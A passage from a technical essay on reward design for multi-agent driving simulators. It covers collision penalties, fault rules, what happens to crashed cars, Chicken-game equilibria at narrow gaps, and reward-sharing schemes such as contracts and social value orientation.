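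### Whether a crash was avoidable

In Waymax, a symmetric penalty would have penalized the Gigaflow policy for all 187 collisions, while a fault-based penalty that followed the researchers' judgements would have penalized it for five. About 78 of the 187 collisions were in scenes that began with an overlap, and penalties for these would have been pure noise. Training avoids this problem because Gigaflow starts cars without overlaps.

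Even in the five avoidable crashes, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found contributing factors such as perception problems or aggressive behaviour by the IDM traffic. In one, their car was trying to avoid a fast vehicle coming up from behind.

People can't review every crash in a training run of a trillion transitions, so a fault-based penalty needs an automatic rule, and its results can differ from human reviewers' judgments. On nuPlan, another benchmark built from recorded traffic, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. The researchers blamed none of them on their own policy. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four to pedestrians who walked into the car, and two to other vehicles running red lights. But nuPlan's automatic score for avoiding at-fault collisions was 98.4 out of 100. The policy lost 1.6 points even though only 1.3% of scenes contained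 any collision, so the automatic rule appears to have counted most of these crashes as the policy's fault.

For training, whether a car could have avoided a crash matters more than whether it was to blame. A driver with a green light can sometimes brake for one that runs a red, and a symmetric penalty, unlike a fault-based one, gives it a reason to. Gigaflow's training traffic includes many such crashes. Up to 5% of the cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. An ordinary car that collides with one of them loses reward regardless of fault, so it benefits from leaving room for other drivers' mistakes. The researchers exclude the erratic cars' experience from the training data, so the policy learns only from the other cars.

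## What happens to the cars after a crash

A crash that slows, stops or removes a car also reduces the reward the car receives for the rest of the episode, regardless of which car is at fault under a fault rule. This lost reward is in addition to the deduction for the crash, and can be larger.

### Two parts of the cost

Suppose a car crashes now and loses a deduction c. Let rₖ be the reward it would have received k steps later without the crash, and r′ₖ the reward it receives instead. Then:

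full cost = c + γ(r₁ − r′₁) + γ²(r₂ − r′₂) + …

The value function estimates sums of this kind, so the same cost can be written more briefly:

full cost = c + γ[V(no crash) − V(after crash)]

Crashing instead of braking lowers the return of the car at the gap by 0.75 + 0.99 × (0.55 − 0.4), or about 0.90. If the crash removes the car, the reduction is 0.75 + 0.99 × 0.55, or about 1.29.

After a crash, a simulator can let the car continue, slow it down, stop it where it is or remove it. The table compares these options for a car travelling at 10 m/s, four seconds from its goal, using the rewards and discount factor of Cornelisse and colleagues.

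| After the crash, the car | Time to goal | Lost future reward | Full cost with a deduction of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| carries on | 4.0 s | 0 | 0.75 |
| drops to 2 m/s, then speeds up again | 5.6 s | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| halts for good | never arrives | 0.67 | 1.42 |
| disappears | never arrives | 0.67 | 1.42 |

A crashed car loses the same amount of reward whether it is halted or removed, but only a halted car blocks the road for the others.

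### What a loss of speed costs

The second row assumes that the car accelerates at 2 m/s² after the crash, so it takes four seconds to get back from 2 to 10 m/s. Its average speed in that time is 6 m/s, and it covers 24 metres instead of 40. In general, a car that drops from speed v to speed u and recovers with acceleration a loses this much distance:

distance lost = (v − u)²/2a

For this car, the result is 64/4, or 16 metres. If the car receives a reward of 0.01 per metre, so that a 100-metre trip yields 1, the slowdown reduces its total reward by 0.16, or by 0.14 with the discounting used above. That is about a fifth of the fixed deduction of 0.75.

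The square in the formula makes the loss much larger for fast cars. The next table assumes that every car drops to 2 m/s and leaves out discounting.

| Speed before the crash | Distance lost | Lost future reward | Full cost with a deduction of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.25 m | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 10 m/s | 16 m | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| 20 m/s | 81 m | 0.81 | 1.56 |
| 30 m/s | 196 m | 1.96 | 2.71 |

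At about 19 m/s, the lost speed reduces the reward as much as the deduction does. If a crash instead cut every car to a fifth of its speed, the distance lost would be proportional to the square of the original speed, as a car's kinetic energy is. A slowdown can therefore make faster crashes reduce the reward more, even when the deduction doesn't depend on speed.

Two cars in the same crash can also lose different amounts even when their deductions are equal. Suppose a car doing 5 m/s pulls out in front of one doing 20 m/s, and both drop to 2 m/s. The car that pulled out loses 2.25 metres and the other loses 81. If each car also receives a deduction of 0.75, the faster car loses about twice as much in total, although the slower one caused the crash. In a rear-end crash at a red light, the striking car is at fault and loses more, because the stationary car has no speed to lose.

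These figures hold if the episode ends at a fixed time, so that the car never makes up the lost metres. If the trip ends at a fixed place, a car that lost 16 metres arrives 1.6 seconds late. This delay lowers the present value of the goal by 15% with the discount factor of Cornelisse and colleagues, and by about 0.5% with Gigaflow's. A slowdown is therefore a very weak penalty for a car that earns most of its reward at the goal and has a long time to get there.

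The effect of slowing a car after a crash also depends on the form of the progress reward. In *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*, Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) trained cars and articulated trucks at speeds of up to 40 m/s. They divide each step's progress by the vehicle's speed, so that fast vehicles don't earn more just for covering more ground. As a result, a vehicle loses less reward when it slows down. Faster vehicles still earn slightly more, because the formula overstates the remaining distance by 1% after each step and divides the resulting deduction by speed too. During training, they also phase out the progress reward and multiply the collision penalty by 2.69. If crashes slowed vehicles in this simulator, the reward lost through slower progress would shrink as the explicit penalty grew.

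No published experiment seems to separate the effect of losing speed from the effect of the reward deduction. A clean test would train otherwise identical policies with only a slowdown, only a deduction, both and neither. The nearest evidence comes from racing. When Wurman and colleagues removed the collision penalties from Sophy, their Gran Turismo agent, it became much too aggressive, even though the game simulates collision physics and contact could still slow it down. This is weak evidence about ordinary traffic, because a racer can gain from a collision that slows its opponent more than itself.

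### Carrying on

Cornelisse and colleagues compare three ways their simulator, GPUDrive, can handle a crash: ignoring the collision, stopping the car or removing it. They give reasons for and against each but no measurements.

If the simulator ignores collisions, a car can crash and still reach its goal, so colliding needs an explicit deduction from its reward. A car that collides several times in one episode can incur the deduction each time. The stated advantage of ignoring collisions is that cars encounter diverse situations, including those that follow a crash. The drawback is that many of these situations are useless for learning to drive.

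A second drawback is that early in training, a car that chooses its actions at random is much more likely to hit something than to reach its goal, so it collects many deductions and few rewards. The value function's estimates can become too low, and PPO then lowers the probability of actions such as hard acceleration, until cars may stop trying to reach their goals. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest increasing the reward for randomness in the choice of action, so that cars reach enough goals by accident to balance the deductions.

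They let cars carry on after a collision for their own policy, which had few collisions on unseen scenes and brought 99.8% of cars to their goals. Cars therefore don't need to lose future reward when they crash for collision rates to be low, at least in nine-second scenes. Qiu and colleagues also let vehicles carry on after a collision. On 512 recorded German highway scenes not used in training, their policy's collision rate between vehicles averaged 0.7%.

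Qiu and colleagues penalize only the vehicle at fault, normally the one behind, and penalize both if neither is clearly behind the other. They found this rule important for stable training, although their published comparisons don't include a version that always penalizes both. Vehicles keep driving after a crash in their simulator, so a blameless driver loses no future reward either. Stopping both vehicles could undo much of the fault rule, because the blameless driver could no longer reach its goal. Reaching the goal is worth up to 3.3, while the collision penalty rises from 1.0 to 2.69 during training, so the blameless driver could lose more than the penalty takes from the driver at fault.

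### Removal

Removing a car after a crash discourages crashes even without a penalty, because the car can reach its goal only if it doesn't crash first. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that this avoids the pessimism problem. Early in training, most advantages are zero because random driving brings neither reward nor penalty. Eventually a car reaches its goal by chance, and PPO makes the actions that led there more probable. They consider these chance successes inevitable on the small Waymo maps if the policy explores enough. On long routes, a car driving at random would be far less likely to reach its goal.

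If the reward is 1 at the goal and nothing is deducted for a crash, a car removed k steps before it would have arrived loses 0.99ᵏ in discounted reward. That is 0.40 for a car nine seconds away, 0.74 for one three seconds away and almost 1 for one about to arrive. The loss is largest near the goal, where a fixed deduction was too small and a blocked car could gain by scraping past the obstacle. With removal, the car gains nothing by scraping past because it never reaches the goal.

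A progress reward given for each metre travelled reverses this pattern. A car that crashes at the start of its trip loses the reward for the whole route, while one that crashes near the end loses almost nothing. Removal also doesn't discourage crashing when a car has no future reward to lose. If traffic blocks its route until the end of the episode, crashing and waiting both return zero, and only a deduction for crashing makes waiting better.

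Cornelisse and colleagues list several practical drawbacks of removing crashed cars. The policy may behave unrealistically if it later drives in a simulation that leaves crashed cars in the scene. Cars may also rarely reach certain situations because they crash and are removed first. Early in training, most cars last fewer than ten steps (one second), and the simulator spends much of its time resetting scenes.

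Some designers, including Distelzweig and colleagues, remove crashed cars and also deduct from their reward. In some experiments with *MADRaS* (2020), an older simulator for several learning cars, a collision subtracts 10 from the reward and ends the episode.

### Removal for careful drivers only

Sisask and colleagues end a driver's run after a collision only if its collision weight C is at least 0.5. They explain that a real drive ends after a crash, so the driver can collect no further reward. When an episode reaches its time limit, they add the value function's estimate of what the car would have earned afterwards, so the driver doesn't lose future reward as it does when a crash ends the run.

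Under this rule, the total loss of reward jumps at the threshold. At 10 m/s, a driver with C just below 0.5 loses about 1.0 and continues, while one with C = 0.5 also loses the reward for every remaining waypoint. If each waypoint is worth 0.25, the total loss before discounting is 3.0 with eight waypoints left and 1.25 with one left.

Exempting the other half of the drivers probably preserves the variety that Sisask and colleagues wanted. If a crash also ended the run of a driver with C = 0, that driver could lose eight waypoints, worth 2.0 in total. That loss would equal the deduction for the most careful driver at 10 m/s, so a driver meant to ignore collisions would have a strong reason to avoid them.

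The threshold is also a rough test of whether removal deters crashes. Drivers with weights just below and just above 0.5 have almost the same deduction, but only those above it lose the rest of their route when they crash. Sisask and colleagues did not make this comparison for collisions between cars. However, the same threshold applies to the separate weight for hitting the road border, and the frequency of those hits was flat above 0.25. It should have dropped at 0.5 if removal had added much deterrence. Perhaps the deduction alone was already enough, or the network, which receives the weight as a continuous number, never learned that the penalty changes abruptly at 0.5.

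### Halting in place

Cornelisse and colleagues compare three options and judge that stopping the car comes closest to the effect of a real crash. The drawback they list is that other cars must also learn to drive around the stopped one.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses this rule in a simulator called Gigapixel. After a collision, a departure from the road or a red-light violation, the simulator sets the offending car's speed to zero and leaves it in place, where it still receives observations. The paper doesn't specify whether both cars in a collision count as offending. Gigapixel uses Gigaflow's speed-scaled deduction and gives a reward of 1 at the goal. With a discount factor of 0.999 and episodes of about 20 seconds, a car that can no longer reach its goal loses a discounted reward of between 0.94 and 1. At 10 m/s, the deduction is 4.0 for the most cautious driver and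 1.0 for the least cautious, so the lost goal reward is about a fifth of the total loss for the most cautious driver and about half for the least cautious.

If cars halt after a crash, it is especially important to deduct the penalty only once, because they can stay in contact until the episode ends. Deducting it at every step would lower the most cautious driver's total reward by 120 over another 12 seconds of contact.

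A halted car can also reduce the rewards of drivers who had no part in the crash. If it blocks a single-lane road until the episode ends, three cars stuck behind it each lose a goal reward of about 1, or about 3 in total. With separate rewards, the driver that crashed is not penalized for this loss. The three followers receive lower returns however well they drove, which adds noise to their training, just as a penalty for an unavoidable crash does.

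The delay is much smaller if there is room to pass. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for multi-agent driving, a collision disables the vehicle and the wreck obstructs its lane, but neighbouring lanes can remain usable. A following car that brakes from 10 to 2 m/s at 4 m/s², changes lanes and accelerates back to 10 m/s at 2 m/s² loses 24 metres, or 2.4 seconds. With Gigapixel's discount factor, this delay lowers the value of its goal by less than 1%. A driver that leaves enough distance to stop and change lanes keeps nearly all its reward, while one that follows too closely may hit the wreck and incur a deduction too.

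About a tenth of the vehicles in Gigapixel's reinforcement learning follow recorded paths and cannot react to a wreck. The learning cars must handle stopped cars as well as vehicles that do not brake for them.

The researchers tested two versions of DrivoR, a planner that works from camera images, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator built from recordings of real roads. The version that had learned by copying human driving collided at an average of 5.27 m/s, while the version trained in Gigapixel collided at an average of 1.95 m/s. For the same car, the higher speed means about seven times as much kinetic energy. This comparison doesn't measure the effect of halting.

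The Gigapixel version learned by copying a teacher policy trained with the collision penalty. The researchers set the teacher's weights at random during training but used a careful setting in the tests. The Gigapixel version's lower collision speed could come from that setting, the speed term in the deduction, self-play or halting. The researchers did not train a version without halting. The average speed also covers only the collisions that happened, so it doesn't show which planner crashed less often.

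Part of the difference comes from the Gigapixel version's more hesitant driving. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, it often gave way and got stuck, while the human-trained version drove fast enough to avoid some of the collisions. On HUGSIM's driving score, which combines safety, comfort and route completion, the Gigapixel version scored 21.6 in those scenes and the human-trained version scored 32.5. Over all scenes, the Gigapixel version scored slightly higher, 38.5 against 35.7.

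## Why a penalty on both drivers produces caution more readily than cooperation

The Gigapixel planner's habit of giving way and then getting stuck is an example of caution, in which a car becomes less likely to go when another car might go too. Cooperation requires one car to go while the other waits. A penalty on both drivers encourages caution directly, because either car can avoid the crash by waiting, but it doesn't determine which one should wait.

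### The gap as a game of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would prefer the other to give way. Suppose two cars play this game when they reach a gap between parked vehicles at the same moment. Each chooses once whether to go or wait, without seeing the other's choice. In this simplified example with made-up payoffs, a car gets 1 for passing while the other waits, 0 for waiting and −c if both go.

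| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −c each | first 1, second 0 |
| **First car waits** | first 0, second 1 | 0 each |

Here c is everything a crash costs one car, including any lost future reward. If the second car goes with probability q, the first car's expected return from going is:

(1 − q) − qc = 1 − (1 + c)q

Waiting always returns 0, so the first car does better by going if q is below 1/(1 + c) and by waiting if q is above it.

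A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no driver can gain by changing only its own, as Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, define it. This game has two equilibria in which one car always goes and the other always waits. The car that goes would give up 1 by waiting, and the car that waits would lose c by going. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each car goes with probability 1/(1 + c) and neither can do better by changing that probability. The possible outcomes then have these probabilities:

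crash: 1/(1 + c)²

exactly one car passes: 2c/(1 + c)²

both wait: c²/(1 + c)²

| Cost of a crash, c | Each car goes | Crash | Exactly one passes | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 6.25% | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 9 | 10% | 1% | 18% | 81% |

Raising c from 3 to 9 prevents about five crashes in every hundred meetings, but it also prevents about twenty successful passes. A designer might well accept that trade, even though the penalty has only made both cars wait more often and has not made them better at taking turns. Each car's expected return is 0 whatever the value of c, because the rewards for passing exactly cancel the losses from crashing.

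The same pattern appears when the round numbers are replaced with the returns calculated earlier from the rewards of Cornelisse and colleagues. In that game, a car that waits while the other goes still reaches its goal and gets 0.55. In the mixed equilibrium, each car goes with probability 55%, so the cars crash in 30% of meetings and both wait in 21%. If the collision deduction were ten times as large, crashes would fall to 0.8% and mutual waiting would rise to 83%. One car would go while the other waited in 17% of meetings, down from 50%.

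### Why the penalty cannot choose who yields

The two equilibria in which one car yields exist for any c above zero. A larger c increases the loss from departing from either equilibrium, but it affects both equally, so the cars need a convention, or a difference that both can observe, to decide who goes.

In *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems*, Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues (2017) study conventions of this kind in simulated traffic. When two cars meet at a junction, a car gets 1 if it goes while the other stops, 0.7 if it stops and 0 if both go. Suppose every car gives way to the right and is on the left in half of its meetings. Each car then goes half the time and averages 0.85. In the same traffic, a newcomer that always stops averages 0.7, one that always goes 0.5, and one that gives way to the left 0.35. All three do worse than the cars that follow the convention,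 so the convention is evolutionarily stable.

Giving way to the left is equally stable, by the same arithmetic. Always stopping isn't stable, because a newcomer that always goes would get 1 every time. If a crash paid −10 instead of 0, cars following either convention would still average 0.85, because they never crash, while a newcomer that always goes would average −4.5. The harsher penalty would make whichever convention the cars already had more stable, but it wouldn't help them find one.

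A signal can also coordinate the drivers. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) uses two cars approaching an intersection to explain the correlated equilibrium, in which players base their choices on signals. Suppose a fair traffic light shows green to one car and red to the other. The car with the green light would lose 1 by stopping, and the car with the red light would lose c by going, so both do best to obey. Each gets 0.5 on average, compared with 0 in the mixed equilibrium.

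Penalties work better in games where one action is always the selfish choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract requiring any defector to pay the other player 1.5 makes cooperating the better choice for both. Chicken has no action that both cars should take, because they crash if both go and neither gets through if both wait.

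### What one shared network learns

Whether training leads to turn-taking or to the mixed equilibrium depends partly on whether the policy can tell the two cars apart. Suppose c is 3, so each car goes 25% of the time in the mixed equilibrium. Two cars with separate networks start slightly off it, the first going 26% of the time and the second 24%. The first car now gains by going more often, since 1 − 4 × 0.24 is +0.04, and the second gains by going less often, since 1 − 4 × 0.26 is −0.04. Each change strengthens the other, until the accidental difference at the start has become a convention in which the first car always goes and the second always waits.

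In self-play, two cars that receive the same observation must have the same probability of going. If that probability falls to 24%, each car gains by going more often, and if it rises to 26%, each gains by going less often, so training pushes it back to the mixed equilibrium of 25%. This equilibrium is unstable for separate networks but stable for a shared network that can't distinguish the cars.

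In practice, one car is usually closer or faster, so a shared network can learn a different probability of yielding for the closer car than for the farther one. It can then break the tie much as two separate networks would. The policy still has to learn which difference to use, and to apply it consistently when the difference is small. In the Gigaflow test with an obstructed highway, cars learned to avoid collisions long before they learned to merge reliably. That order is consistent with the model, although the cars' other rewards also shaped what they learned.

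Yan and Liu (2026), in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, make a more general argument about penalties on both drivers. They consider rewards that combine terms for a car's own driving, such as speed and comfort, with penalties that are equal for both cars in a pair. They argue that these rewards create a Markov potential game. In such a game, a single function called the potential changes by exactly as much as any one car's return when that car changes its policy. Cars that each improve their own return therefore all raise the same quantity, and simple gradient learning ends at an equilibrium. For two cars that go through the gap with probabilities p and q, the potential is:

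Φ = p + q − (1 + c)pq

It reaches its highest value, 1, when either car goes and the other waits. The theory therefore guarantees that learning will settle, but does not determine which car will yield.

The proof also assumes that when one car changes its action, the other cars' trajectories stay the same. This is true when each car chooses only once, as in Chicken, but not when drivers watch each other and brake in response. The guarantee therefore may not extend to the policies that Yan and Liu train.

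In Yan and Liu's experiment, one car merges from a ramp into a lane with eight others. One network controls all the cars, and its inputs include a flag for the lane and an index for each car, which let it treat the merging car differently. The penalties grow as two cars get close or are due to reach the merge point at the same time. Yan and Liu trained the network to maximise the potential, a score common to all the cars, instead of each car's separate return.

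In one test scene where copies of the policy drove every car, the cars ahead accelerated and the cars behind slowed down, which opened a gap. Over 500 scenes, the merging car had no collisions among copies or among IDM vehicles. When the traffic kept a constant speed, it collided in an average of 15.4 scenes and averaged 1.8 m/s, compared with 11.0 m/s among copies and a target of 15 m/s. The policy appears to have learned to cooperate with drivers that reacted in the expected way and to slow down around those that didn't. A policy trained alone among IDM vehicles collided about as often in constant-speed traffic, with 15.6 collisions, so training with other learners didn't solve that problem.

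### When drivers can watch each other

The one-shot model leaves out most of what happens as the cars approach the gap. The learning cars choose a new action at every simulation step, so a car that starts to go can still brake. At 10 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², it can stop before the gap if it is at least 10 metres away. If one car passes that point first, the other can observe that it can no longer stop in time and give way.

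Even without such cues, being able to try again makes a deadlock less serious. Suppose that whenever both cars wait, they play the same game again, and that letting the other car pass first still pays 0. The mixed equilibrium keeps the same probability of going in each round, because the chance to try again is worth 0 on average. The cars play until at least one of them goes, and the probability that the meeting ends in a crash is:

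1/(1 + 2c)

If the cars try again whenever both wait, 14% of meetings end in a collision when c is 3 and 5% when c is 9. A meeting takes an average of 2.3 rounds in the first case and 5.3 in the second. The higher penalty therefore increases the share of meetings in which one car gets through safely from 86% to 95%, but the cars take more than twice as long. The one-shot model overstates the harm from mutual waiting, provided that the cars try again, which the Tartu policy's car didn't do when it met oncoming traffic in CARLA.

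*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a more detailed version of the game of Chicken, called Sequential Chicken. A vehicle and a pedestrian approach a crossing point along lines of squares, and on each turn each moves either one square (slow) or two (fast). Both want to arrive quickly, and the model expresses the penalty for a collision as an amount of time. The value of each position depends on the values of the positions that can follow it, so a computer can solve the game backwards from the crossing point.

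In the solution, each player's probability of yielding on a given turn rises towards one half as the players get closer. Neither player ever yields with certainty, because the other would then have no reason to slow down. Once one player slows while the other doesn't, the difference in their movement breaks the tie, acting as a signal that the one-shot game lacks. Both players then move fast for the rest of the approach, and the one that didn't slow passes first.

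Soni and Fox tested this with a real vehicle and 27 people, each of whom made 20 crossings. As people neared the crossing point, the cumulative probability that they had yielded rose from about 0 at four metres to almost 1, close to the model's prediction. The collision cost that best fitted their behaviour was only three seconds of delay. This is far too low for a real crash, and Soni and Fox suggest that people were partly avoiding the discomfort of a near miss. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, and a passenger could stop it at any time. There were three emergency stops, and the people involved said they had been testing the passenger. The result supports the idea that people settle priority gradually, but provides little evidence of how they value a serious collision.

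Two human drivers also negotiate through movement. The human data in *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (2026) come from an experiment in which pairs of drivers approached a merge point in a simulator, with no rule about priority. Each controlled only a pedal, and they worked out who would go first by speeding up and slowing down.

### Merging without an agreed order

A merge is harder than the gap in that waiting may not be safe. Schester (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Autonomous Driving Highway On-Ramp Merge*, studied this with a simple grid game. A merging car and a highway car each move forward one, two or three squares at a time, and neither may stop. Schester concludes that some collisions are unavoidable in such situations and that preventing all of them may require a central controller.

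The later paper by Schester (2024), *A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cites this earlier work as establishing an impossibility result: two vehicles that decide separately and without coordination can't have controllers that are guaranteed to be collision-free. A stripped-down case shows why. Suppose two cars are level with each other at the same speed, and each can only speed up or slow down. If they make the same choice, they reach the merge point together. If both follow the same rule and speed up with probability p, the probability that they make the same choice is:

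p² + (1 − p)²

If two cars independently use the same random rule to decide whether to speed up or slow down, the chance that they make the same choice is never less than one half. If they had ten chances to choose, and one differing choice were enough to separate them, the risk of never separating could fall to about 1 in 1,000, but no rule of this kind could bring it to zero. A visible difference between the cars, such as which one is ahead, could remove the risk. In the grid study, merging cars did better by speeding up when ahead and slowing down when behind. If both cars follow that rule, only near-ties remain difficult.

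Collisions can be very rare even when avoiding them cannot be guaranteed, and Schester found that learned controllers came close to ideal ones. The first set-up had one merging car and two highway cars. In each training episode, a highway car kept a constant speed, changed speed at random or used its own learned policy. In tests with ramps of 60 metres or more, the merging car had no collisions from any starting position. If both cars acted ideally, collisions were avoidable on ramps of 50 metres or more. At 50 metres, the learned controllers crashed from only one starting position, in 2% of tests.

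Most of the remaining collisions happened when the cars started nearly level. On a 40-metre ramp, the merging car crashed in 20% of tests when it started level with the nearest highway car and in 44% when the two were offset by one metre in one direction. It never crashed when the offset was 10 metres or more. A larger set-up with a second merging car gave similar results when highway traffic left reasonable gaps. However, its published test table covers only highway cars that kept a constant speed or changed speed at random, so it measures how well a car fits in around others and provides little evidence about whether two learning cars can coordinate who goes first.

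The behaviour later in training looks more like pure caution. After about 7 million of 10 million episodes in the larger set-up, the policies for both merging and highway cars chose maximum braking in every situation. Schester's tests used a better version saved at 4.3 million episodes. In the smaller set-up, the best controllers braked more often than they accelerated, but a further shift towards braking late in training came with more collisions. Braking by both drivers may not prevent a collision, because cars that are level stay level if they brake equally.

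The size of the penalty may have contributed. A successful merge earned 1,000, while the penalty for a collision was 100,000 for the driver at fault and, as printed, 1,000,000 for the other driver. (In the grid game, the driver at fault received the larger penalty.) Even the smaller penalty cancels the reward from 100 merges. With c = 100 in the one-shot model, each car goes about 1% of the time and both wait in 98% of meetings. But Schester didn't compare penalties, and attributes the constant braking to training that got stuck at a poor solution, so the braking can't be blamed on the penalty alone.

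### Adding the other car's deduction

A designer might try to make drivers more considerate by subtracting both cars' collision deductions from each driver's reward. In the side-swipe example, this gave each driver the right incentive to take care. At the gap, it only replaces c with 2c, because the other car's deduction applies only when both cars go. With c = 3, the probability of going in the mixed equilibrium falls from 1/4 to 1/7. Crashes fall from 6.25% to 2% of meetings, but mutual waiting rises from 56% to 73%, and exactly one car passes in 24% of meetings, down from 37.5%.

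The driver still ignores the delay it causes. Suppose the first vehicle is a small car that would lose two seconds by stopping, and the second is a loaded truck on a slope that would lose ten. The small car should wait. But if the truck yields, the small car gets 1 for going and 0 for waiting, and neither deduction applies because there is no crash. The small car's reward doesn't include the truck's ten-second delay, so the wrong order remains an equilibrium however large the penalty is.

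To change that, the small car's reward would have to include the truck's progress as well as its damage. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes intersections without signals as conflicts over priority. In one of its examples, a car whose reward accounts for overall efficiency learns to let another vehicle go first when that helps traffic as a whole.

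## Rewarding drivers for each other's progress

### An ambulance behind slower cars

A driver can greatly reduce other drivers' rewards without hitting them. In Emergency Merge, a simulated road that Christoffersen and colleagues used to test contracts between learning agents, an ambulance approaches a merge behind one or more cars. The ambulance loses 100 reward per time step until it reaches the end of a stretch of road beyond the merge, while each car loses 1 per step. The cars' top speed is a quarter of the ambulance's. Built-in controllers prevent collisions and handle merging, so the learned policies control only forward acceleration.

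A collision penalty can't help here, because the controllers already prevent crashes. Suppose a car could save the ambulance 20 steps by waiting five steps. The car would lose 5 in reward and the ambulance would gain 2,000, but a car that maximises its own reward would keep going.

The contract makes waiting worthwhile for the car. Before anyone drives, the ambulance proposes a transfer rate between 0 and 100, and the contract applies only if every car accepts. When the ambulance crosses the merge, it gives each car behind it reward equal to the rate times that car's distance behind. A car that is still ahead gives the ambulance reward equal to the rate times its distance ahead. At a rate of 1, a car that ends up 10 units behind instead of 10 units ahead gains 20 in reward, which is more than it loses by waiting the five steps. The transfers only move reward between vehicles, so the total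 rises only if the ambulance gets through sooner.

Christoffersen and colleagues ran the experiment five times each with two, four and eight vehicles. They compared contracts with separate training, in which each vehicle maximised its own reward, and joint training, in which one controller chose every vehicle's actions to maximise the total reward. Contracts produced a significantly higher total than separate training and about the same total as joint training, although the paper shows the results only as bar charts, without numbers. Contracts also did better than a scheme in which vehicles could give reward away at any step but couldn't commit to doing so. Under that scheme, a selfish ambulance has no reason to give reward to a car that has already let it through.

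They also proved a more general result for games in which every agent observes the full state. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, total reward is as high as possible in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game. The proof assumes that only one agent can propose contracts, and that agent keeps the whole gain. In the example, the ambulance could offer the car just enough to cover its loss of 5 and keep the other 1,995. The guarantee can fail if several agents may propose contracts, and on a real road many drivers might want to propose them. Drivers also observe only part of the traffic, not the full state. Finally, the designers had to write a rule for transferring reward specifically for this merge.

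### Putting a weight on another driver's reward

A designer can also make cars yield without payments, by including the other driver's reward in each driver's own:

R = (1 − w)·own + w·other's

A driver with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 0.5 counts both rewards equally. In Emergency Merge, a weight just above about 1% could be enough to make a car wait for the ambulance. If each step the car waits saves the ambulance one step, waiting is better for the car when 100w is greater than 1 − w.

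Many driving studies use an angle from social psychology instead. This is the usual form of social value orientation, a number that sets how much weight a driver gives to others' reward relative to its own:

R = cos φ·own + sin φ·other's

At 0° the driver counts only its own reward, at 45° it counts both rewards equally, and at 90° it counts only the other's. A negative angle rewards it for making others worse off. The two forms are equivalent for weights between 0 and 1, with tan φ = w/(1 − w), so a weight of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 23°. Their multipliers differ in size (at 45° both are 0.71 instead of 0.5), but multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

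In the earlier example, a small car would lose two seconds by stopping and a loaded truck would lose ten. The weight can correct who goes first. If the small car arrives first and can choose whether to go, it does better to wait when 2(1 − w) is less than 10w, which is true for any weight above one sixth.

### Two considerate cars at the gap

The weight is less useful when both cars must choose at once, as in the game of Chicken at the gap. If a crash still costs each car c, a weight of w on the other car's reward gives these payoffs:

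| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| **First car goes** | −c each | first 1 − w, second w |
| **First car waits** | first w, second 1 − w | 0 each |

The crash payoff stays at −c, because each car counts a share 1 − w of its own loss and a share w of an equal loss to the other. Passing first is now worth 1 − w instead of 1, and letting the other car pass is worth w instead of 0. If the other car goes with probability q, going and waiting have the same value when

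(1 − q)(1 − w) − qc = qw

which gives

q = (1 − w)/(1 + c)

The table shows the mixed equilibrium for c = 3.

| Weight on the other car | Each car goes | Crash | Exactly one passes | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 6.3% | 37.5% | 56.3% |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% | 66.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 21.9% | 76.6% |

Equal concern therefore makes both cars more cautious, much as a larger penalty would. A selfish car with a crash cost of 7 would also go 12.5% of the time. Each car's own expected reward rises from 0 to 0.0625, the most each can get if the two choose independently and have the same probability of going. A fair traffic light would give each of them 0.5.

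Repeated attempts can make the problem worse. If the cars try again whenever both wait, and waiting carries no penalty, each car goes with probability (1 − 2w)/(1 − w + c) in each round. With c = 3, raising the weight w from 0 to 0.25 halves the share of meetings that end in a crash, from 14% to 7%, but the average meeting takes 4.0 rounds instead of 2.3. At a weight of 0.5, neither car ever goes, because a car that counts both rewards equally gains nothing by being first and risks a crash by going. On a real road, delay would be a loss for both cars, which would give each a reason to move.

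### Getting past parked cars

In *Learning to Robustly Negotiate Bi-Directional Lane Usage in High-Conflict Driving Scenarios*, Killing, Villaflor and Dolan (2021) also studied the gap between parked cars. Two cars drove towards each other along a residential street with six to eight vehicles parked on each side. Each car repeatedly chose whether to follow the shared lane, pull over or stop, without knowing when the other would next decide.

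When the cars were within 80 metres of each other, the reward at each step was

[(1 − w)·own speed + w·other's speed]/10

Killing and colleagues call the weight cooperativeness and drew it at random between 0 and 0.5 for each car. Each car's input included its own weight but not the other car's. The reward for getting through was 8, the penalty for running out of time was 3, and the penalty for a collision was 3 or the car's speed in metres per second, whichever was greater. At the target speed of 8 m/s, the collision penalty therefore equalled the reward for getting through. Only the speed term was shared, so each car kept its own bonus and collision penalty.

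The researchers tested six weights for each car and ran each of the 36 pairings on 1,000 street layouts. Under one of the best policies, a car with a weight of 0.3 succeeded 99.5% of the time, whatever the other car's weight. Cars with higher weights took longer to get through.

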